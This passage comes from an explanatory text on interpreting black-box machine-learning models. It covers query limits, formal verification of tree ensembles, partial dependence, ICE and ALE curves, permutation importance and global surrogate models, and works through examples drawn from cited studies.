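Real records also cluster around common combinations, so 0.001% understates how well they cover the cases a model is likely to be given. But gaps can appear even with very few features. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data came from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, with four features each. Only four sites were more than 2.5 km from a free face,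 such as a river bank, and had shaking below 0.35 g (35% of the acceleration due to gravity). The ground had not spread at any of them. A model that added up the outputs of 100 trees was 82.5% accurate on test data but gave a 54% probability of spreading for one combination of feature values in this range. Because so few sites fell in the range, the mistake could hardly affect the accuracy figure.

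### Smoothness, weights and formal proofs

Tree ensembles can approve two similar applicants but reject someone between them, so real models are not always smoother than the argument assumes. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the output flips and flips back within a tiny range, as if a university rejected students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepted one with 8.65. They found such glitches in almost every model they examined. In a breast-cancer model, a slight increase in one measure of cell deformity made the predicted likelihood of malignancy drop sharply and then rise again. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

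The objection is stronger for neural networks, most of which have no sudden jumps. If an analyst knows how steep a network can be, each query limits the possible outputs nearby. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey how many queries it takes to approximate a function. The proofs rely on "fooling functions", which are zero at every queried point and large across most of the remaining space. A simple example outputs each input's distance from the nearest queried point. This function is never steep, but an analyst who sees only the query results cannot distinguish it from its negative or from a function that is zero everywhere.

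Suppose each of a model's d features ranges from 0 to 1, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1/16 then takes at least 2ᵈ queries, even if the analyst only wants the model's average output. For 30 features, that is about 1.07 billion queries.

Even a very smooth function can take many queries to approximate. Krieg and Ullrich also consider infinitely smooth functions whose values and derivatives all stay between −1 and 1. Guessing zero everywhere would never be wrong by more than 1. Guaranteeing a smaller error for every input takes at least 32,768 queries with 30 features, and more than 10¹⁵ with 100. The number grows more slowly under some stricter definitions of smoothness, so they reject the general claim that smoothness does not help. They find that knowing a function's structure is often more useful, for example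 that it is a sum of functions of a few variables each. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) likewise explains that if the resources needed still grow exponentially when only smoothness is assumed, no learning method can avoid that growth without different or additional assumptions.

Smoothness is more useful for narrow questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move a model's output by more than 1%. An analyst who knows a suitable limit on how steeply the output can change needs about 20,000 queries to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the analyst cannot learn the limit from queries alone.

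Averages are easier to estimate if the analyst chooses queries at random and accepts an error that is small in expectation rather than guaranteed to be small. With 10,000 random queries, the typical error in the estimate of a model's average output is at most about 1% of the output's typical size, however many features there are. Query access therefore supports many statements about what a model does on average, but it is much weaker support for statements about what the model always does.

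If a model is simple and merely secret, its owner can explain it by looking inside. The owner of a deep network can use the weights to work out the linear formula for any one region of inputs, which no number of queries could guarantee, but the next region may have a different formula. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives the example of a function that uses only x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and only x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. Someone who read only the formula for the negative side would conclude that x₃ and x₄ were irrelevant. A large network has far too many regions for anyone to compare their formulas one by one.

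Formal verification can check all the regions together. Kumar translated the 100 trees into a logical formula, much as Izza and Marques-Silva did with their forests, and specified that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. A solver then either finds an input that breaks this rule or proves that none exists within the chosen range. Here it took less than a second to find a site where raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted risk.

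Kumar then retrained the model under a constraint that stopped any tree from lowering the predicted risk as shaking increased. A sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases, so the solver could check each tree separately, and it proved in 0.6 seconds that the rule held. Accuracy dropped to 69.3%, and the new model still broke three other rules, including one against predicting spreading at sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m.

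This result means that the fourth step of the argument is too simple. The retrained model is still a black box, because nobody can follow its 100 trees, but one general statement about it is certain. A readable model can also still need a solver. Kumar tested a mostly white-box model that adds up curves for single features and for pairs of features. The shaking curve showed that risk sometimes fell as shaking rose, but it was harder to see that the other features could outweigh deep groundwater. The solver found an example, a site with groundwater at 5 m and an 84% predicted probability of spreading.

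Verification still depends on someone stating the right rule, and it is difficult for large models. Finding glitches in tree ensembles is NP-complete, although Chandra and colleagues could search most of their models, with up to 1,000 trees, in about an hour and a half. Neural networks are harder to verify, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe this as an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One task in such a competition might be to prove, within a time limit, that no small change to one image of a handwritten digit alters a network's answer. A successful proof would cover only images close to that one.

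### Patterns that hold for only one outcome

The direction of an effect can also depend on the outcome. With two outcomes, the probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. With three or more, a change that raises one outcome's probability may raise or lower another's.

Suppose a bank's model can refuse an applicant, approve a standard loan, or refer the applicant to a private-banking team. Let x be income on some scale, and let the scores for the three outcomes be 0, x and 2x − 2. The model turns these into probabilities in the usual way, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

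| Income (x) | Refuse | Approve | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The probability of refusal always falls as income rises. The probability of approval rises at first, then falls as referral becomes more likely. An analyst who studied only refusals might wrongly conclude that more income always helps an applicant get a standard loan.

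Even when a model predicts only two outcomes, a condition can be enough for one outcome without its opposite being enough for the other. In the three-test tree for predicting arrest, having more than three prior offences is enough for a prediction of arrest, whatever the person's age and sex. But having three or fewer is not enough for a prediction of no arrest, since the tree predicts arrest for the 22-year-old woman with two prior offences. This is because the tree predicts arrest if any one test succeeds, but no arrest only if all three fail.

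The credit model with hundreds of conditions for refusal works the same way. One condition is enough to explain a refusal, but explaining an approval means showing that the applicant met none of them.

A saliency map is a heat map that marks the pixels most important to an image-recognition network's score for a given class. Rudin gives the example of a photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both maps show where the network finds relevant information but not how it uses that information, so neither explains why the answer should be a dog instead of a musical instrument. According to Rudin, the maps look alike because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class.

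Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing. Rudin therefore objects to the common practice of showing a map only for the correct class, since the maps could look just as reasonable if the network were always wrong. Her example is a single photograph, and she gives no figure for how often the maps for different classes match. A user can check a given case by generating the map for a second class. If the two maps match, they may still show which parts of the picture the network doesn't use, but they don't explain why it predicted one class rather than the other.

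## What partial dependence shows and what it hides

The partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the most popular way to estimate what a model does on average, and it requires only query access. It plots the model's average prediction against the value of one feature, so it reduces a forest of hundreds of trees to one line per feature.

### From a table to a curve

The partial dependence (PD) of a model f at a value v of the chosen feature is

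PD(v) = E[f(v, C)]

Here C stands for all the other features, and E means the average over the whole population. Analysts rarely know the whole population, so they average over the n records they have, with cᵢ standing for the other features of record i:

PD(v) ≈ [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)] / n

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income and debts, both in thousands of euros, and the bank has three records. To draw the PD curve for income, an analyst takes these steps:

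1. Choose some incomes to test, here 20, 30 and 40.
2. Set every applicant's income to 20, leave the debts alone, and run the model on all three.
3. Average the three scores.
4. Do the same for 30 and 40, and join up the averages.

| Applicant | Real income | Debts | Score at income 20 | Score at income 30 | Score at income 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | **3** | 8 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 2 | **7** | 14 |
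| C | 40 | 6 | −2 | 3 | **10** |
| Average (PD) | | | 1 | 6 | 13 |

The scores in bold use the applicants' real data. The other six are for hypothetical applicants, such as someone with C's debts and half of C's income.

The model behind this table is income²/100 − debts, and the PD curve is income²/100 − 3, where 3 is the average debt. PD has recovered the model's function of income, shifted by a constant. The same holds for any model that is additive in the chosen feature, meaning f = g(x) + h(C). Averaging over C leaves g(x) unchanged and turns h(C) into a constant, however complicated h is. In a linear model, the slope of the PD curve is the feature's weight.

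PD can also recover the shape of a feature's effect under some interactions. If the model is a product, f = g(x) × h(C), the PD curve is g(x) times the average of h, so only the scale changes unless that average is zero.

### A flat curve for an important feature

That average is zero in Goldstein and colleagues' example function, where a unit of x₂ adds 5 to the output if x₃ is at least 0 and subtracts 5 otherwise. All three features range evenly and independently from −1 to 1, so the average of x₁ is 0 and x₃ is at least 0 half the time:

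PD(x₂) = 0.2 × 0 − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × ½ = 0

The PD curve for x₂ is flat, yet the term containing x₂ accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the function's output (8.33 out of 8.35). The curve for x₃ is flat too, because x₃ only determines the sign of x₂'s effect and x₂ averages zero. Only x₁, which accounts for the remaining 0.2%, has a sloping curve. An analyst who kept only the features with the steepest curves would therefore discard x₂ and x₃.

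Goldstein and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model (an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) on 1,000 noisy records from this function. The model's PD curve for x₂ was about as flat. More data would not have helped, because the average effect is zero.

The average also depends on the mix of records. If x₃ were at least 0 in 80% of them, the PD curve would have a slope of −5 + 10 × 0.8 = 3, although no record has a slope of 3. Two hospitals using the same model on different patients could therefore get different PD curves.

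### One curve for each record

Goldstein and colleagues proposed plotting the individual curves as well as their average. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction for one record as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. In the bank's table, each applicant's row of scores is an ICE curve, and the PD curve is the average of the three. The three curves are parallel, with A always scoring 5 points more than C. Any additive model gives parallel curves, so curves of different shapes reveal an interaction. For x₂ in the example function, half the curves rise and half fall, so the plot looks like a large X.

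Real plots are messier, because hundreds of curves start at different heights and cover each other up. One remedy is to shift all the curves to start from the same point. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a random forest trained to predict house prices in districts of Boston. The PD curve for the age of the housing was nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. But some of the shifted ICE curves rose and others fell, and by the right-hand edge the differences reached about 14% of the range of prices in the data. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms separated most of the rising ones from the falling ones, which showed the team that the effect of age depends on the number of rooms.

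They also plotted the slope of each curve. Nearly all the slopes were close to zero until the age feature reached about 60. Above 60, some were positive and others negative, so the interaction was confined to districts with older housing.

An interaction in the model may still come from noise in the training data. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues used a test modelled on a police line-up. They generated 19 datasets in which the feature had no interactions, trained the same kind of model on each, and hid the real ICE plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The plot for treatment in their depression trial was easy to spot. The plot for acidity in white wine was not, so there is weaker evidence that acidity interacts with other features in the wines themselves.

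ICE plots do not measure how strong an interaction is or show which other feature causes it, according to *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022). Colouring the curves by rooms worked because someone thought to try that feature.

### Averaging over cases that do not occur

PD can also be misleading when features are correlated. To compute PD at an income of 20, the analyst assigns that income to everyone, including people whose other features make it very unlikely. The model then has to extrapolate for these people, and those predictions are weighted the same as any others in the average.

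In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) demonstrated the problem using two nearly equal features. The 200 data points lay close to the line x₂ = x₁, between 0 and 1. When x₁ is 0.3, x₂ is almost always between about 0.15 and 0.45. But partial dependence at x₁ = 0.3 averages over every value of x₂ in the data, so about 70% of the inputs in the average have no real points near them.

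The outcome to predict was x₁ + x₂², with no noise. Because this formula is additive, the correct curves are a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. Apley trained a decision tree with 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation (repeatedly testing a model on data held out from its training). The tree was accurate near the line where the data lay but greatly overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, so its PD curve for x₁ was much too high at the low end. Errors in the opposite corner made the curve for x₂ too low at its low end.

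Apley then added noise to the outcomes and trained neural networks on 50 fresh datasets. In cross-validation, the networks explained about 97% of the variance in the outcome, almost the most any model could given the noise. But many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The test points lay along the same line as the training points, so test accuracy didn't reveal these errors.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why random forests predict unreliably in corners of the feature space that contain no data. A tree's prediction is the average outcome of the training records in one leaf, so the leaf covering an empty corner must extend to where there are records. Depending on the tree's last few splits, that leaf may reach records where both features are high or records where both are low, and the forest averages over trees of both kinds. In their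 simulation the outcome depended only on x₁, but in the empty corners the forest's predictions also depended on x₂. Neural networks failed in a different way, with networks trained on different samples making widely different predictions away from the data.

ICE curves have the same fault, because each curve contains only one real record and the rest is hypothetical. Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking the real record on each curve with a dot. In their wine network, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose, then began to climb. The climbing part had no dots, so the network was extrapolating there, probably from the high-alcohol wines.

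The choice of test values can make the curve misleading even when features are independent. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, point out that evenly spaced values are a poor choice for a skewed feature with outliers. If one applicant earns fifty times as much as the rest, most of the curve covers incomes that nobody has. Using evenly spaced percentiles of the data avoids this.

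### Marginal plots and accumulated local effects

The obvious remedy is to average only over records that really have the value in question. The result is a marginal plot:

M(v) = E[f(v, C) | x = v]

In practice, the analyst averages the predictions for records whose value of x is close to v. Using only the bold scores in the bank's table gives 3, 7 and 10 instead of 1, 6 and 13. The curve now rises by 4 and then by 3, while the model's function of income rises by 5 and then by 7. They differ because applicants with higher incomes also have larger debts, and the marginal plot includes the effect of those debts in the curve for income. Apley's two features show the same bias. Since x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the marginal plot for x₁ follows x₁ + x₁² and the plot for x₂ is almost identical, so neither shows the effect of its own feature alone.

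Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x | x = z] dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value of x up to v

The expression inside the integral is the average slope of the model at z, taken only over records that have x = z. Tree models have no slopes, so in practice the analyst uses small steps:

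1. Divide the range of the feature into K intervals with about the same number of records in each.
2. For each record in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's upper end and once at its lower end, leaving the other features alone. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Starting from the left, add up the averages to get the height of the curve at the end of each interval.
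5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the records is zero.

In the bank's table, A and B fall in the income interval from 20 to 30. Moving A across it raises the score from 3 to 8, and moving B across it raises the score from 2 to 7, so the average rise is 5. Only C is in the interval from 30 to 40, where the score rises by 7, from 3 to 10. The ALE curve therefore rises by 5 and then by 7, as it should. C's debts can't distort it because they are the same in both of C's predictions and cancel out. Nobody's income has to move by more than 10, either.

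The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola for Apley's tree and for all 50 neural networks, including those whose PD curves were useless.

ALE still averages out opposing effects, however. In the example function, x₃ is independent of x₂, so the average slope is again −5 + 10 × ½ = 0 at every value of x₂, and the ALE curve is flat, like the PD curve. Whenever a feature is independent of all the others, its PD and ALE curves have the same shape.

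An ALE curve is also harder to put into words. Suppose it rises by 12 between incomes of 20 and 40. The first part of the rise comes from people earning between 20 and 30, and the second part from people earning between 30 and 40. If the model has interactions, raising a person's income from 20 to 40 may not raise the score by 12 for anyone.

### Shuffling a feature has the same fault

Extrapolation also affects permutation importance, a popular way of ranking features that Breiman introduced along with random forests. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the records, and the more this increases the model's error, the higher the feature ranks. Hooker and Mentch note that if a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

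Hooker and Mentch tested the method on simulated datasets of 2,000 records with ten features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, with a weight of 1 for each of the first five features and 1.2 for the ninth. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the ninth. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, because a straight line fitted to such data stays accurate in regions with no data. The fault therefore requires both a flexible model and correlated features, which Hooker and Mentch call a very common combination.

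They found a similar discrepancy in real data on hourly bicycle hire, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and queried the already trained model. It looked quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, because the new model could learn to do without it.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) restrict the shuffling so that the new records stay realistic. Their main method predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part they cannot predict. It converts every feature to a bell-shaped distribution before these steps and converts it back afterwards, so that no value leaves its original range.

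They applied this to the Boston housing data with a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. It was their most accurate model, explaining about 92% of the variance in test prices. With ordinary shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots had the highest importance, about 220. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so shuffling that column made the model far worse than predicting the average price for every house. With restricted shuffling, its importance fell to 0.72, and that of the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. The property tax rate and access to main roads then ranked highest.

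The effect depended heavily on the type of model. In a neural network, ordinary shuffling also inflated the importance of the tax rate and road access, but these features ranked highest either way. A random forest was hardly affected. One likely reason is that a forest's prediction is an average of prices from the training data, so it can't fall outside their range, as a product of two features can.

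Restricted shuffling can make a feature look unimportant even when the model relies on it. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the correct importance of the first feature is 0.167 if the features are independent. With a correlation of 0.9 and restricted shuffling, it is 0.033, less than the value for a feature with half the weight, because the second feature already contains most of the same information. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this as serious a problem as extrapolation, since the model gives the first feature the same weight whatever the correlation. They propose an importance measure that adds up small local changes, as ALE does.

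Part of this dispute is about what importance means. Restricted shuffling measures what a feature adds to the others, which is what someone deciding whether to stop collecting it needs to know. A measure like Zhu and Apley's shows how strongly the model's output responds to the feature. Ordinary shuffling can measure either when features are independent, but it does neither reliably when they are dependent. Using ALE steps in an importance score doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two such scores on the same simulation, and one ranked the features wrongly.

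### When partial dependence is the better choice

Apley's examples so far were designed to make PD fail, which makes ALE look better. Apley also tried both methods on census records of 30,162 people, using boosted trees to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The PD and ALE plots were nearly identical. The main practical difference was speed. A PD curve took about nine minutes and an ALE curve about nine seconds, because PD needs one prediction per record for every test value, while ALE needs only two per record however many intervals there are.

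PD needs less data than ALE because every point on a PD curve is an average over all the records, while each step of an ALE curve uses only the records in one interval. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the curves by training models on simulated data with known true curves. In one test with independent features, they used 250 held-out records to estimate curves with about 100 points. For a feature with interactions, the ALE curves had about three times the variance of the PD curves when the models were well-tuned boosted trees, and about forty times when the trees were deliberately overfitted.

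The ranking reversed in another test, where two features had a correlation of 0.9 and interacted. With 10,000 records, a fifth of them held out to compute the curves, the mean squared error for the first feature was 0.18 for PD and 0.005 for ALE, each measured against its own true curve. The PD error was only about 0.002 for an additive model with pairwise terms, which had the right form for this function. This fits Apley's explanation, because a model of the right form can extrapolate correctly, unlike boosted trees.

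Analysts have long disagreed about whether to compute partial dependence curves on training data or held-out data. Heiß and colleagues found that held-out data are preferable in theory, but in their simulations the bias from using training data was negligible and mattered less than the training set's larger size.

Molnar and colleagues note that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is to a feature outside the range of the data. An engineer who wants to know how a credit model would treat a combination of income and debts absent from the data has to run the model on that combination. PD does this directly, although an ICE curve would do so without averaging the predictions.

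When two features are strongly correlated and also interact, it may be unclear what a single curve should show. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, where both features follow bell curves around zero with a positive correlation ρ. The PD curve for x₁ is flat because x₂ averages zero. The ALE curve is U-shaped. Records with a high x₁ tend to have a high x₂, so raising x₁ further raises the product, and the average slope at x₁ = z is ρz. Adding up these slopes gives ρx₁²/2. Either curve is defensible, but Apley regards the question as largely academic, because nobody should interpret a feature's curve by itself when that feature interacts so strongly with another.

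### Splitting the data into regions

Computing PD for two features at once and drawing the result as a surface can reveal an interaction between them. For x₂ and x₃ in the example function, the surface would show both slopes. But 30 features have 435 pairs, and each surface shows only one.

Recent methods instead group records whose ICE curves have similar shapes and draw a separate PD curve for each group. Herbinger and colleagues do this with a decision tree. They centre every ICE curve on zero so that only its shape matters. Then they try every split on every other feature and keep the one that leaves the curves within each group most alike. They repeat this within each group until further splits bring little improvement. In the example function, a single split at x₃ = 0 would separate the rising curves from the falling ones and leave no variation within either group.

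They tested the method on a slightly harder version of that function, in which x₃ strongly changes the effect of x₂ and x₁ changes it a little. They trained a random forest on 500 records and applied the method to its curves for x₂. The method's tree split first on x₃ and then on x₁, and the resulting groups removed 97.5% of the variation between the curves' shapes. An earlier method, VINE, clusters the curves first and then looks for rules to describe the clusters. On the same forest, it could leave curves of clearly different shapes in one group, depending on how many clusters the analyst asked for.

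They also trained a forest on records of 891 Titanic passengers. The overall PD curve showed the predicted chance of survival falling until about age 20 and then levelling off. Splitting the passengers by sex, class and fare showed that much of this fall came from men and boys in the middle and lower classes, whose predicted chance dropped steeply between infancy and their twenties. For women in the upper classes or with expensive tickets, the predicted chance was high at every age. Splitting removed 64% of the variation between the curves, so the group averages still hid more than a third of it.

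Splitting works best when an interaction switches on or off at some value, as in the example function. With x₁ × x₂, the slope for x₁ changes gradually as x₂ changes, so a small number of groups will each still contain a mix of slopes. Deeper trees reveal weaker interactions but produce more curves to read.

Regional PD curves still extrapolate if the features are correlated. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) acknowledges this in describing a version that finds regions for several features at once. Researchers have therefore combined the remedies. *RHALE* (2023) adds a measure of how much the local effects vary around the ALE curve. *Effector* (2024), a software package, draws regional versions of both PD and ALE and scores each average curve for how much variation it hides. For x₂ in the example function, such a score would at least show that the flat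 line averages very different effects.

### What an uncertainty band covers

A PD curve is usually drawn as a single line, which makes it look exact. Analysts can add a band by retraining the model on several samples of the data, drawing the curve each time, and shading the range in which most of the curves fall. A wide band shows that the curve depends heavily on which sample the model was trained on. Such a band would have shown that the PD curves of Apley's neural networks differed greatly from one dataset to the next.

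A narrow band is less informative, because it does not cover errors that every retrained model shares. In Heiß and colleagues' test with correlated features and 10,000 records, the PD curves of the tuned boosted trees typically differed from their average by about 0.06, but that average was typically about 0.42 away from the true curve. A band of two standard deviations would have been narrow and would have excluded the true curve along most of its length. A band also does not show the variation that averaging hides, so for x₂ in the example function it would be a narrow strip around a flat line.

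### Questions that partial dependence can and cannot answer

A PD curve can answer these questions about a model:

- **What would the average prediction be if every record had this value?** This is the definition of PD, so the answer is exact for the records in the data, however strange some of the combinations are.
- **What function of this feature does the model use?** The curve gives the answer up to a constant, provided that the model is additive in the feature.
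- **Does the prediction always rise with this feature?** A curve that falls anywhere proves that it does not, since an average can't fall unless at least one ICE curve does. A curve that rises everywhere proves nothing about individual records.

It cannot answer these:

- **Does the model ignore this feature?** A flat curve is compatible with large effects that cancel out. ICE curves that are all flat are much better evidence.
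- **Would a higher value help this applicant?** That requires the applicant's own ICE curve.
- **Which features interact with this one?** Regional methods can suggest candidates.
- **How does the prediction change among realistic cases when features are correlated?** ALE is the safer choice, given enough records in each interval.
- **Would changing the feature in real life change the outcome?** PD, ICE and ALE curves all describe the model, which may have learned a correlation that has nothing to do with cause and effect.

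## Copying the whole model with a simpler one

A global surrogate is a simple model trained to copy the black box's predictions over all inputs, so that people can read the whole copy. Partial dependence, by contrast, describes one feature at a time.

### Training the copy

Making a surrogate requires only query access:

1. Choose a set of inputs, which can be the training records, new records or invented ones.
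2. Run the black box on all of them and keep its predictions.
3. Train a small tree, a rule list or a linear model to reproduce those predictions. The real outcomes play no part.
4. Measure how closely the copy matches the black box on inputs that were not used in step 3.

The result of step 4 is the surrogate's fidelity. For yes-or-no predictions, analysts usually report the share of inputs on which the two models agree. For numerical predictions, they usually report R²:

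R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two models' predictions) / (variance of the black box's predictions)

A perfect copy has an R² of 1. A copy that always gives the black box's average prediction has an R² of 0.

In the partial dependence example, the bank's model is income²/100 − debts. Its three real applicants have incomes of 20, 30 and 40 and scores of 3, 7 and 10. The best linear surrogate that uses only income is 0.35 × income − 3.83, which gives scores of 3.2, 6.7 and 10.2. Its R² on these applicants is 0.993. A line fits three points easily, but the result would be similar for thousands of applicants whose debts rose with income in the same way.

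The surrogate matches the scores without using debts, because applicants who earn more also owe more. For someone who earns 40 and owes only 1, the bank's model gives 15 and the surrogate still gives 10.2.

### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the black box. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match real outcomes, such as whether applicants repaid their loans. Faithfulness is whether the surrogate reflects how the black box computes its outputs. The bank's surrogate has high fidelity on the real applicants but is not faithful, because it leaves out a feature that the black box uses. We can't tell from the example whether either model is accurate.

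Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far fidelity and accuracy can differ. A neural network trained to predict medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.87 against the real costs. A linear surrogate copied the network with a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² against the real costs was 0.67. An ordinary linear model reached 0.78, higher than the surrogate because it was fitted to the real costs rather than to the network's predictions. The 8% of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included much of what made the network better than a linear model.

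A single fidelity figure can also hide large differences between groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of homes by income. The linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 for both that range and the top 10%, but only 0.289 for the bottom 10%. Despite the similar fidelity in the first two groups, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was much higher than the network's in the middle range and about 9% lower in the top 10%.

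People usually assume that features appearing high up and often in a surrogate tree are important in the black box, and that features directly above or below one another may interact. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) describes this convention but warns that few theoretical guarantees support it, and recommends always reporting error measures with the tree.

### A surrogate that finds almost nothing

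The simplest surrogates fail on Goldstein and colleagues' example function, in which x₃ reverses the effect of x₂. In the best linear surrogate, the weight of x₂ is zero because its opposite effects cancel out, as they do in partial dependence. The weight of x₃ is also zero, so the surrogate is just 0.2x₁, with an R² of about 0.0016.

The usual algorithms for growing trees can miss the importance of x₃, even though a tree seems better suited to a function that is a rule about x₃. They grow trees greedily, taking whichever single split most reduces the variation within the two resulting groups. Splitting at x₃ = 0 or on x₂ gains nothing, because the average output is zero on both sides. Splitting on x₁ removes only about 0.1% of the variance. In a sample of 1,000 records, chance differences between groups can easily exceed that, so the first split is close to arbitrary. If the tree did split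 first on x₁, the usual reading would be that x₁ is the most important feature.

Yet a tree that splits at x₂ = 0 and then at x₃ = 0 has four leaves, with predictions of 2.5 or −2.5, and an R² of 0.75. An algorithm that requires every split to improve the fit will not find this tree. Adding the product x₂ × x₃ to the linear surrogate also brings R² to 0.75, but the analyst has to think of adding it.

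A tree with a linear model in each leaf does better still. One split at x₃ = 0, with 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ in one leaf and 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ in the other, reproduces the function exactly. A method called SLIM finds this split at its first step because it tests each candidate split by fitting a linear model on each side and adding up the errors.

An analyst can recognize the poor surrogates by their low R². The linear copy, with an R² of 0.0016, is clearly worthless. The flat partial dependence curve for x₂ comes with no such warning, so an analyst could mistake it for a finding.

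### How closely real surrogates match

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of turning a forest into a simpler model, using 67 public datasets and 11 simulations. Most of the surrogate trees were limited to about ten leaves. On the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23. A plain linear surrogate beat SLIM on only three, but was among the best three methods on 14. For those 14, one set of weights may be a good enough summary, and it is easier to read than a different set in every leaf. On the 39 datasets with categorical outcomes, inTrees was the best method on average. It extracts rules from the forest's own trees and arranges a selection of them in an ordered list.

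Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether each surrogate used the same features as the forest. The method that matched the forest's features best picks the forest's most typical tree. For numerical outcomes, however, that tree's predictions were comparatively far from the forest's, and in one simulation it had 671 splits. In a simulation where the outcome depended on an either-or combination of two features, much like the one in the example function, a method called RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but relied on a rather different set of features. They conclude that close predictions alone do not justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's. Their results are mostly rankings, so they show which method came closest more clearly than how close it came.

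Language models can now write surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model queried 32 models that predicted outcomes such as death, without seeing inside them, and a typical run took 16 minutes. Its surrogates had a higher R² than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. The average gap between surrogate and model was 0.126 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's surrogates. A gap of 0.126 is about three percentage points when the predicted probability is near 50%. The researchers had expected tree models to be the hardest to copy, but neural networks were. The lowest mean R² for any model was 0.923.

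### Must a simpler copy be wrong?

Rudin argues that a surrogate simpler than the black box must be wrong for some inputs, because a surrogate that matched it perfectly would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. If the surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones cannot trust any of them.

Two models can have identical outputs and very different forms, however. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, built single trees that give the same prediction as a forest for every possible input. Their algorithm starts from the boxes that the forest's cut-points mark out. It finds the smallest tree for each group of neighbouring boxes by trying the possible splits and combining the smallest trees for the two parts, skipping splits that cannot lead to a better result. They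 tested it on forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The average sizes were:

| Data | Leaves in the whole forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit risk | 47 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 22 |
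| Average | 51 | 227 | 33 |

In three of the six cases, the exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest. Those forests were more complicated than the functions they computed, so a simpler copy could match them on every input. This refutes the claim that explanations must be wrong, but it supports Rudin's other point, because anyone with a 12-leaf tree that always gives the forest's prediction no longer needs the forest.

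The exact tree for the breast-cancer forest, by contrast, has 890 leaves, more than the 683 patients in the data, and few people would call that an explanation. Many of the leaves cover combinations of features that no patient in the data has. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every split that had no training records on one side, which reduced the tree to 36 leaves. The pruned trees no longer match the forests everywhere, but their average accuracy on test data was 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forests. (The pruned pulsar tree is slightly larger than the exact tree in the table because pruning started from the shallowest exact trees, which can have more leaves than the smallest ones.)

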